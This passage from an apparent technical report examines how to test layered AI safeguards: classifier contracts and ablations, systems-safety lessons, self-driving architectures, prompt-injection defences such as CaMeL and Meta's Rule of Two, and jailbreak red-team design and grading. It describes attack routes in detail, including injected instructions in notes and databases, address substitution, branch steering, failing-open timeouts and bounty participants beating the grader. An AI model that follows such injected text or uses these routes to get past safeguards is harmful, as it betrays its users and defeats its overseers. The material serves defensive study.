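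The 85% figure means that about 850 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks under the old classifier would no longer happen. Those 850 include harmless requests that the old classifier blocked and any harmful ones that the new classifier misses, and a count of fallbacks doesn't distinguish the two. Anthropic gives no miss rate for either version. To show that the new classifier is better, and not just more lenient, Anthropic would need to publish how often each version blocks harmless requests and misses harmful ones on the same test sets.

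The fallback model had also changed by August, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The classifier only has to flag a request, so it can work with either. The switch still affects safety because everything the classifier correctly flags now goes to a newer and presumably more capable model. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability. Somebody has to check that assumption again each time the fallback changes, even if the classifier stays the same.

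### Testing a layer on its own

A component test needs a written contract that specifies what the layer receives, what it must return and what it may assume about the rest of the pipeline. Here is an invented contract for an exchange classifier that covers cybersecurity:

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Input | The request and the answer so far, in any language |
| Output | "Allow" or "flag", with a category from the written policy |
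| Misses | At most 2% of the attacks in the test set |
| False alarms | At most 0.3% of harmless coding requests |
| Time | A decision within 150 milliseconds |
| If the classifier fails | The pipeline withholds the answer |
| Assumptions | No text reaches the user before the decision, and the fallback model cannot do the prohibited tasks |

The tester then measures both kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Suppose the contract allows 60 false alarms in 20,000 harmless coding requests. The tester ranks the requests by score, sets the threshold to flag only the top 60, then applies that threshold to a set of known attacks and counts the misses. The final figures should come from fresh requests and attacks, because a threshold chosen to suit one set tends to perform better on that set than on others.

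These counts are only as accurate as the labels. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's written scope, and a false negative as a miss on content inside it. Two reviewers can check whether the scope is clear enough by labelling the same requests separately. If they disagree on 5% of the requests, a measured miss rate of 2% is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, and the developer should clarify the scope first.

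The next step is to test the classifier on unfamiliar data. If the tester splits a collection of attacks at random, close variants of one attack will end up in both the training set and the test set. For a harder test, the tester can leave a whole language, file type or class of attack out of training and use it only for testing. The test set should also include harmless examples of the same kind, since a classifier can appear to catch unfamiliar attacks by flagging everything unfamiliar.

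Fault injection means breaking the layer on purpose, in a test copy, to find out what the rest of the pipeline does. Engineers can stop the classifier, slow it down, garble its output or load an old version. The most important result is whether the pipeline fails closed, by withholding the answer, or fails open, by letting it through. Suppose a classifier misses 0.2% of attacks but times out on 0.5% of them, and the pipeline fails open. Out of 100,000 attacks, 500 get through because the classifier times out and another 199 because it misjudges them. Improving the classifier's accuracy would not stop the 500. An attacker who learned which requests cause timeouts could make timeouts far more common.

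Finally, the tester confirms that all traffic reaches the layer. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own apps and developer platform, and said when the model returned that it would also restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A developer can send a harmless marked request through each route and check that the classifier flags it. It can also compare totals, which would catch a forgotten older route that bypasses the classifier. If the pipeline delivered a million answers in a day and the classifier logged 991,000 decisions, 9,000 answers went out unchecked.

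The contracts also help engineers diagnose a failed end-to-end test. If the pipeline has logged what crossed each interface, engineers can look for the first layer that broke its contract and repair it. If every layer met its contract, the contracts themselves are wrong or incomplete.

### An ablation with three layers

An ablation switches layers off to measure how much each contributes. Three layers give eight possible settings. The table below uses invented results for an input classifier, an activation probe and an exchange classifier, arranged in series. The tester runs the same 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests in every setting, with the model's own refusals left on.

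| Input classifier | Probe | Exchange classifier | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 600 | 40 |
| On | Off | Off | 320 | 130 |
| Off | On | Off | 280 | 90 |
| Off | Off | On | 70 | 75 |
| On | On | Off | 140 | 165 |
| On | Off | On | 50 | 150 |
| Off | On | On | 30 | 105 |
| On | On | On | 20 | 175 |

The exchange classifier provides most of the protection. On its own, it reduces successful attacks from 600 to 70, and removing it from the full pipeline raises them from 20 to 140. The input classifier stops 280 attacks on its own, but in the full pipeline it stops only 10 that the other layers would miss, and it accounts for 70 of the 175 refusals of harmless requests. The developer might remove it or loosen its threshold. The probe stops 30 attacks that the other layers miss and adds 25 refusals, a much better trade-off than the input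 classifier's.

Testing only the full pipeline and the three versions with one layer missing can understate the effect of removing two layers. Removing the input classifier lets 10 more attacks through, and removing the probe lets 30 more through. The table shows that removing both lets 50 more through, not 40, because either layer alone can stop some attacks that the exchange classifier misses. The error could be much larger with two near-identical layers. Removing either one would change almost nothing, so a developer might conclude that both were unnecessary.

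Another way to divide the credit is to average what each layer adds over all six orders in which a developer could install the layers. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Of the 580 attacks that the three layers together stop, the exchange classifier's share is about 303, the probe's is 153 and the input classifier's is 123. These shares fairly summarize how much each layer can contribute, but they are a poor guide to whether to keep it. For example, removing the input classifier would let through only 10 more attacks, even though its share is 123.

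Each added layer doubles the number of on/off combinations. Seven layers have 128, so a developer might test only the full pipeline, each version with one layer missing and each version with two missing, which takes 29 runs. The tester should run each chosen combination rather than infer its results from separate logs, since measured error rates can differ from predicted ones when layers interact. In a cascade, the tester must also decide whether switching off a probe that controls escalation sends the next classifier all the traffic or none of it, because the two choices give very different results.

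### Layers that are hard to separate

Refusal training can't be switched off in this way. It changes the same network that writes the answers, and nobody can identify a part that only handles refusals. To measure what refusal training adds, a developer needs a second version of the model without it, and the two versions may differ in other ways as well. The developer also can't replace refusal training without training the model again.

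Activation probes are separate programs, but they are poor modules by Parnas's criterion because they depend directly on the protected model's inner workings, which change whenever the developer trains the model again. A classifier that reads only text is less affected by such changes, because a new model still produces text. The probe takes the least compute to run of any layer, but it is also one of the layers most closely tied to a particular model. A developer that updates its model every month has to retrain and retest the probe every month, which could offset some of the compute saved.

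An interface can also leave out information that a layer needs. Separate input and output classifiers are easy to test alone, but each receives only half of the exchange, which is why Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier. A wider interface gives a part more evidence but makes it harder to replace. Parnas could favour narrow interfaces because a programmer can list exactly what a sorting routine needs, but nobody can list in advance everything that might bear on whether an answer is harmful.

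### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-version experiment with John Knight, has a more basic objection to judging a whole system by its parts. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she defines a failure as a part not doing what its requirements specify. Many accidents in complex systems happen without any such failure, through interactions between parts that all meet their requirements.

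Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its landing legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise. But the software was required to treat such a signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so it shut them down while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the loss, because the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

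The same thing could happen in an AI pipeline. Suppose a developer vets a security company and exempts its account from the cyber classifier. The classifier skips exempt accounts, as its specification requires. A year later, the company uses the same account to run a public chatbot, which the developer's terms of service allow. Strangers can now send the model requests that the cyber classifier doesn't check. The vetting, the classifier and the account system would each still pass a component test.

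In Anthropic's 2025 red teaming, a fault of this kind let red teamers receive more text after the classifier raised a flag. A test of the classifier alone would have counted that flag as a success.

Dividing the system also divides the people who build it into teams. Parnas described a module as an assignment of responsibility, and Leveson shows how decisions made separately can together cause an accident. Before the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, killing 193 people, different groups made decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo and scheduling. Each group's choices made sense given the information it had, but none knew how its choices affected the others. A company with separate teams for access, classifiers and products could have the same problem.

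Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Reliable parts therefore don't prove that a system is safe, but testing them separately is still useful. Testers can measure how often a classifier fails, and a bad one is easier to find and repair on its own. Leveson does not object to dividing systems, either. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) attribute the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors and flights into phases, and carefully limit how an aircraft passes from one to the next. They also keep enough distance between aircraft to correct a mistake before it does harm.

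For a pipeline, this suggests having few connections between layers and testing each assumption those connections depend on. The invented contract above assumes that no text reaches the user before the classifier decides. Testing the classifier alone cannot confirm this, so the tester has to run it with the program that displays the answer, delay the classifier's decision, and check that the screen stays blank.

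### One network or several in self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies disagree about whether to divide the driving system into modules or train a single network. The dispute matters here because the companies have had to say how they would test each design.

Tesla replaced its modular system with a single neural network, knowing that this would make faults harder to trace. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, saying in 2025 that the company had used the modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug". Elluswamy said Tesla switched because it found human values very difficult to write into code. He gave the example of a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would struggle to write a rule for that choice, but a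 network can learn it from human drivers. Elluswamy also lists evaluation and safety guarantees among the main challenges of using a single network.

Wayve, a British company, has trained a single network since its founding in 2017. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that adding hand-written rules to a learned system often gives "the worst of both worlds". He calls it naive to expect engineers to trace an intelligent machine's decision to a single line of code. But he says that more data alone will not remove the network's errors, and that its architecture has to support a safety case based on behaviour.

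That approach relies mostly on tests of the whole system. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, describes a simulator that Wayve built to evaluate end-to-end driving systems, since real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce. The journalist Norihiko Shirouzu reports that Wayve's network also produces a safety map of surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths, which would give testers something to check besides the steering.

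Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, takes nearly the opposite position. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and vehicle control as layers that engineers develop and refine independently. The company fixes its core safety rules in advance instead of having a network learn them, and says this keeps the system stable and interpretable. Fixed rules are easier to test because an engineer can check a proposed manoeuvre against them without knowing how a network chose it. Mobileye has since developed a layer for slower reasoning about context, separate from the fast decisions on which safety depends (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

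Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses early self-driving designs, which used one model for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, as "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. The company has moved to fewer, larger models, but it rejects a single black box. A separate onboard layer checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from taking it.

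Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system divided into learned parts. The parts pass each other learned lists of numbers, which can carry details that no engineer thought to specify. Waymo trains the parts together, so a bad driving decision leads to corrections in perception as well as planning. The system also produces a compact description of objects and roads that engineers and other programs can check. According to Understanding AI, if engineers know what objects are in a scene, they can check whether the perception part found them all. An AI pipeline could similarly pass detailed information between its parts and add a readable output for testing. For example, it could give a classifier the full exchange and require it to return a category from a written policy as well as a score.

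Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and they failed to meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. That would be the most relevant evidence in the dispute, but neither its post nor the interview in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives figures for the comparison. Axios also points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has years more driving data than its rivals. Waymo's long record on the road supports its system as a whole, but cannot show how much the division into parts contributed.

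The designs may also be more similar than the companies' descriptions suggest. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, and suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down their systems' modular features for marketing. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said in 2025 that there was no consensus on whether to have a few large components or just one. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much of the system's intermediate work engineers should be able to inspect, and whether a separate part should be able to overrule the network.

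Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to look for bad driving, so that the driving model is not "grading its own homework". But according to Waymo's 2025 account, the driver, the Critic and the simulator all derive from one foundation model, which also produces signals for checking the car's proposed path. If that model handles an unusual object badly, the car may drive towards it, the simulator may never generate it and the Critic may not flag the error. Testers could test for this shared failure by deliberately corrupting the foundation model's output, for example by deleting an object from its description of the road, and checking whether the separate safety layer still stops the car.

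## Separating instructions from untrusted data in AI agents

Developers of AI agents can also assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and limit what it can do afterwards. The usual way to mislead an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, to make it act against its user.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, and this affects which safeguards help. Against jailbreaks, a developer can close an extortionist's account and train a classifier to recognise ransomware. The victim of a prompt injection has only made an ordinary request, and closing their account would add to the harm. The action the attacker wants may look ordinary too. Forwarding an invoice to an outside address is routine if the user asked for it but theft if a stranger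 did, so a classifier that looks only for dangerous content may miss the attack.

### Detecting bad text or limiting its effects

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Willison (2025), who coined the term, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of that stream and treat the rest only as data.

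One response is to detect injected instructions, either by training the model to ignore them or by running a classifier over everything the agent reads. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that detectors make attacks harder, since the attacker has to fool two models, but cannot guarantee protection. In tests by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Meta's classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 326 of 935 injected instructions. Willison argues that even a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

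The alternative is to limit what an agent can do in response to any text, whether or not anyone recognises the text as an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material should not be able to trigger actions with harmful side effects. A simple sandbox, which restricts the programs and connections an agent can use, is too coarse for this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message.

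### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's email address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

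1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It opens the notes and labels their contents with their source and the people allowed to read them.
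3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address.
4. The interpreter stores both values with labels showing that they came from the notes. The planning model never receives the values themselves.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that checks the action, its details and their labels. If the policy allows email only to trusted addresses, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

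If an attacker who can edit the notes adds an instruction to send every file to another address, it has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But if they replace Bob's address with their own, the program will run as written and send them the document. Willison's earlier proposal, which also separated a planning model from a quarantined one, had this weakness. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to fix it.

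A more precise policy could avoid some of the approvals. If the document's label lists Bob as a permitted reader, the interpreter could send it to Bob's address without asking and refuse any other address. The attacker could still change which document Bob receives, but only to another that Bob may read.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) separates the guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan, though it can affect which planned branch the agent takes. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call. Neither part depends on whether the attacker's text fools the quarantined model.

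The guarantee depends on other assumptions. The user's request must be trustworthy, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that users sometimes paste in text from an attacker's website. CaMeL also treats the output of some tools as trusted, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). The policies must cover the actions that could do harm, and the interpreter must track every label correctly.

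In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter does not always do so. For example, a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, but the interpreter updates labels only for steps that run. Garby and colleagues built an alternative interpreter and gave machine-checked proofs that its labels do not leak in this way. Testing might never have found the fault, because only a program written in a particular way exposes it.

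The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies enabled, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read an injected instruction in a database, and a coordinating agent included the resulting text in its request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated the text as an instruction from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own plan, much as each part of the Mars Polar Lander worked as specified. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any tool output from entering the instruction channel.

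### Results with and without CaMeL

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 harmless tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. The current version has 949 pairings of these tasks with injected goals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results for CaMeL, which eliminated nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later reruns support the finding about attacks, but several found a much larger drop in task performance.

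In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, mostly small, with and without CaMeL. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 and compared results with its policies off and on.

| Test | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No defence | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% |
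| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, policies off | 0.8% | 69% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, policies on | 0% | 37.5% |

In a further rerun, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks.

Small models have trouble writing the programs CaMeL needs. On 8 of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, and on one model 68% did. Repeated repairs also made CaMeL use more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL reduces task success less on stronger models. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

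The banking results help separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the policies. Garby and colleagues judged that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that no sensible plan for the task would contain, so the plan alone should stop it. With the policies off, only five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded in total. Switching the policies on stopped all the attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed.

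Those figures understate how much the policies can help, because most of AgentDojo's attacks try to give the agent new instructions, which the fixed plan already handles. Choi and colleagues tested attacks that tamper with data instead. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all of them, but every other defence tested, including CaMeL with its normal policies, let through between 22.2% and 50%. A developer who expects attackers to alter addresses or account numbers therefore needs the policies, and probably stricter ones than the defaults.

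### Injection rates for current models

Recent models resist simple injections much better than older ones, even without CaMeL. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive red teaming has succeeded against every frontier model tested. A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent does very little. Xu and colleagues found that no attacks succeeded against four small models protected by DRIFT, a rival defence, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack.

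Attack success rates in system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

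If attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance per attempt would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts, not 200. Evidently, some attacks almost always fail against the model while others succeed quickly, and this same unevenness makes safeguard layers fail together. For an agent that reads thousands of pages a day, the success rate after many attempts is more useful than the rate per attempt, because an attacker can plant an injection on many pages with almost no effort.

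Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest injection rate yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. On tests of coding and computer use, its scores fell between those of Opus 4.8 and an earlier preview of Mythos.

### Simpler ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL belongs to a wider family of designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models, so they recommend building agents that can do less. They describe six design patterns, which remain vulnerable to different attacks.

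| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Change the details of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Give a wrong answer about its own document |
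| Dual LLM | A planning model refers to untrusted values by name, and only a quarantined model reads them | Change the values |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps taken before the removal |

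A customer-service chatbot that only links to orders and settings pages loses little by using an action selector, but a research assistant could not do its job that way because it has to read what it finds.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that developers can apply to a list of an agent's tools. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

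- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or allow it to send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

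The request to send Bob the document involves all three properties, because other people can edit the notes, the files are private and the email leaves the system. Under the Rule of Two, the agent therefore needs supervision. CaMeL can run most of the request unsupervised and stop only when the document is about to go to an untrusted address. It needs labels and policies to do this, whereas a small team could apply Meta's rule in an afternoon. Meta says the rule supplements other precautions and does not cover mistakes by the agent or less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

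### Google's layers for an agent in Chrome

A web-browsing agent is hard to fit into any of these patterns because the next click often depends on what is on the page, and a planner that never reads the page lacks the information to choose it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a compromise in which Google lets the main planning model read web pages, accepts that this makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, and uses other layers to restrict what it can do.

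A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only information about the action, not the unfiltered page, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. But the page may have compromised the planner that proposes the actions, and the critic can make mistakes, so it does not provide the kind of guarantee CaMeL does.

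"Origin sets" limit which websites the agent can use for a task. The agent can only read some sites, but can read, click and type on others. A separate function that has no contact with untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. If the user is buying ingredients for a recipe, for example, a compromised agent should not be able to open their employer's website. Google launched a simpler version that keeps only the list of sites where the agent can read, click and type, and planned to adjust the system as it learned how the limits affected users.

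Chrome also asks for confirmation before the agent visits listed sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to" pause before purchases, payments and messages as well, since it has to recognise such a step first. A classifier checks every page for injections while the planner works.

The fixed checks, such as the list of sensitive sites, are easy to test separately, and they work even if every model in the pipeline is wrong. The critic and the classifier cover cases that nobody listed in advance. Parker gives no figures but says that Google measures the attack success rate with automated attacks on simulated malicious sites and uses it to judge each engineering change.

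### Writing policies and asking for approval

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and update its policies. An agent's own model could write them for each request, but Xu and colleagues found this unreliable on the models they tested, and larger models did not write better policies. Against Progent, a defence that works this way, 676 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The policies also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make during attacks, depending on the model, and agents completed fewer tasks even when there was no attack.

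Their alternative, CapLite, uses fixed rules to derive a policy from the tool descriptions. It commits to every change before reading any tool result, and makes a change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other value that determines whom or what the change affects. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of harmless tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. But it could not send Bob's document without asking, because the user never typed Bob's address.

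Policies can also stop a task after the agent has done most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that investigates an alert at length, then fails because it lacks approval to disconnect a computer. Their CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, it reports that path to the planning model, which can add the missing approval step. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it has to consider paths that would never occur in practice.

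When a policy does not settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is an attack. The user would face an attack about once every 200 days, after approving thousands of harmless requests, and might well approve it too. The CaMeL paper, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, and Meta all warn about this kind of fatigue. Approvals are more useful when they are rare and specific. CaMeL's labels could help by showing the user why approval is needed, for example because Bob's address came from notes that someone outside the company had edited.

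### Harm within permitted actions

Some tasks require the agent to take instructions from untrusted material. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attack replaces the file with a false bill. Garby and colleagues' agent made the false payment in two of its 1,296 attacked runs, both on this task. The agent did what the user asked, using the file the user chose. Tracking where the data came from can prevent this only by forbidding payments based on the file, which would also block payment of the real bill. The CaMeL paper places this case outside its threat model.

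The problem is larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might encounter. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

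A plan with more branches gives an attacker more options. Foerster and colleagues describe "branch steering", in which misleading content on the screen causes the quarantined model to report something false, and the agent follows a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Every action is in the plan, so control-flow integrity still holds. Policies are also harder to write here, because the same click could close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first, but found that attackers could get past such checks.

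*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes that, before the agent reads anything untrusted, each branch of its plan gets a list of the sites and tools it may use. Nothing on the screen can add to the approved sites. A false report can still send the agent down the wrong branch, but the agent can then visit only the sites that branch allows. If the plan needs a security-critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, the system asks the user for it before the task starts.

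## Attacking the assembled pipeline

A developer who has tested every layer and restricted every tool must still test whether the assembled pipeline stops a determined attacker. The result depends heavily on how the developer sets up this end-to-end test and grades the answers.

### Setting up the test

A typical test of safeguards against misuse has seven steps:

1. Freeze the configuration that customers will use, including the model, the classifiers and their thresholds, the standing instructions, any fallback model and every route to the model.
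2. Choose the harmful requests that testers must get answered.
3. Decide what the testers will know about the pipeline, how many attempts they have and what feedback they get.
4. Define a useful answer before anyone has produced one.
5. Put the same requests to the model without its safeguards.
6. Send harmless requests through the frozen pipeline to measure false refusals.
7. Let the testers attack, and record every attempt, including the failures.

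The first step went wrong in a test of GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI reports in the model's system card that AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Changing the pipeline during a test also makes the results hard to combine, because early and late attempts face different defences.

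The choice of requests can change the result just as much. In Anthropic's first bug bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found that only four reports contained a useful answer to the hardest of the ten questions, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. They recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. A developer can also withhold some questions and test each reported jailbreak on them without modifying it. This would help with borderline cases, such as a participant in a later Anthropic test who got answers to all eight questions but had to rework the technique for some of them and supply parts of the last answer.

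Anthropic told the bounty participants how the pipeline was built. For most of the programme, they could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try again. Real attackers would get less help, and most lack the expertise to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Generous feedback makes the test stricter and partly compensates for testers having less time than a patient attacker.

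Two pipelines with the same average failure rate can perform very differently against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose one pipeline has an independent 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any of 100 requests. Another never fails on 90 of those requests but fails half the time on the other ten, so its average failure rate on a single attempt is also 5%. After ten attempts at each request, the first pipeline has failed at least once on about 40 requests and the second on ten. OpenAI accounts for this in its multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra by counting a defence as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if all *n* attempts fail.

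### Comparing with the unprotected model

An attack can fail because the safeguards stopped it or because it would never have worked. To separate the two, testers need an unprotected model, usually a version of the same model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. They can then compare three results:

| Prompt | System | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| The plain harmful question | Unprotected model | The best answer the model can give |
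| The attack prompt | Unprotected model | How much the attack itself spoils the answer |
| The attack prompt | Whole pipeline | What the attacker would actually get |

Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of the bounty participants' prompts on several versions of the system. The unprotected model gave useful answers about 16% of the time. This rate fell to 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier added as well. The unprotected model's rate was low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers, so even a model with no safeguards would not have given them the information they were supposed to get.

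Without the baseline, a tester might credit the pipeline with stopping 99.5% of attacks. However, about 84% of the prompts would have failed even with no safeguards. The safeguards stopped about 97% of the rest. That is still a strong result, but it means about 3% got through, six times the 0.5% implied by the first figure.

### Why usefulness has to be measured

An attack may also get past every filter but make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack formats on Claude Opus 4, whose score on the GPQA Diamond science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one format and 49% with the other.

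Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and 49% under the second. A test that counted any answer that got past the filters as a success would score the two attacks equally, even though the first yields answers little better than guesses on questions of this difficulty.

Errors matter more when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model, intended only as an illustration, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. They base that figure on their most successful red teamer. If the project has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance could be much higher, because an attacker can ask again, combine several jailbreaks or fill a gap from a textbook.

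The science scores do not measure harm directly either. An attacker may need easier facts than those GPQA tests, and the disguise may damage those answers less. The drop in scores is a reason to grade the answers from each successful attack rather than dismiss the whole class of attacks.

### Grading by rubric

A large test produces far too many answers for experts to read them all, so Anthropic has a language model apply a rubric, a checklist of what a useful answer would contain. To write the rubric for one question, Sharma and colleagues got five answers from an unprotected model. A language model listed the key topics in each answer, typically eight to 18, along with phrases that would show an answer covered them. It then merged the five lists, keeping what several answers had in common.

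An attack success rate means little without the pass mark, which is set relative to what the unprotected model achieves. Suppose a rubric has 12 topics and the unprotected model covers eight on average. An answer would pass with four topics in the bounty, which required half the unprotected model's level, and with two in Anthropic's automated tests, which required a quarter. Under the strictest standard, which requires detail similar to the unprotected model's, it would need about eight. An answer covering five topics would therefore count as a successful attack under the first two standards but not the third.

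For the automated tests, Sharma and colleagues added two steps that used language models. One model translated disguised answers into plain English so that the grader would not miss a harmful answer written in code. The other checked at the end whether the answer addressed the original question. The bounty did not include this final check, and participants exploited its absence. In the most successful reports, they mainly asked a harmless-looking variant of the question or got an answer so long that it touched on many topics by accident. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these participants had mostly beaten the grading rather than the safeguards.

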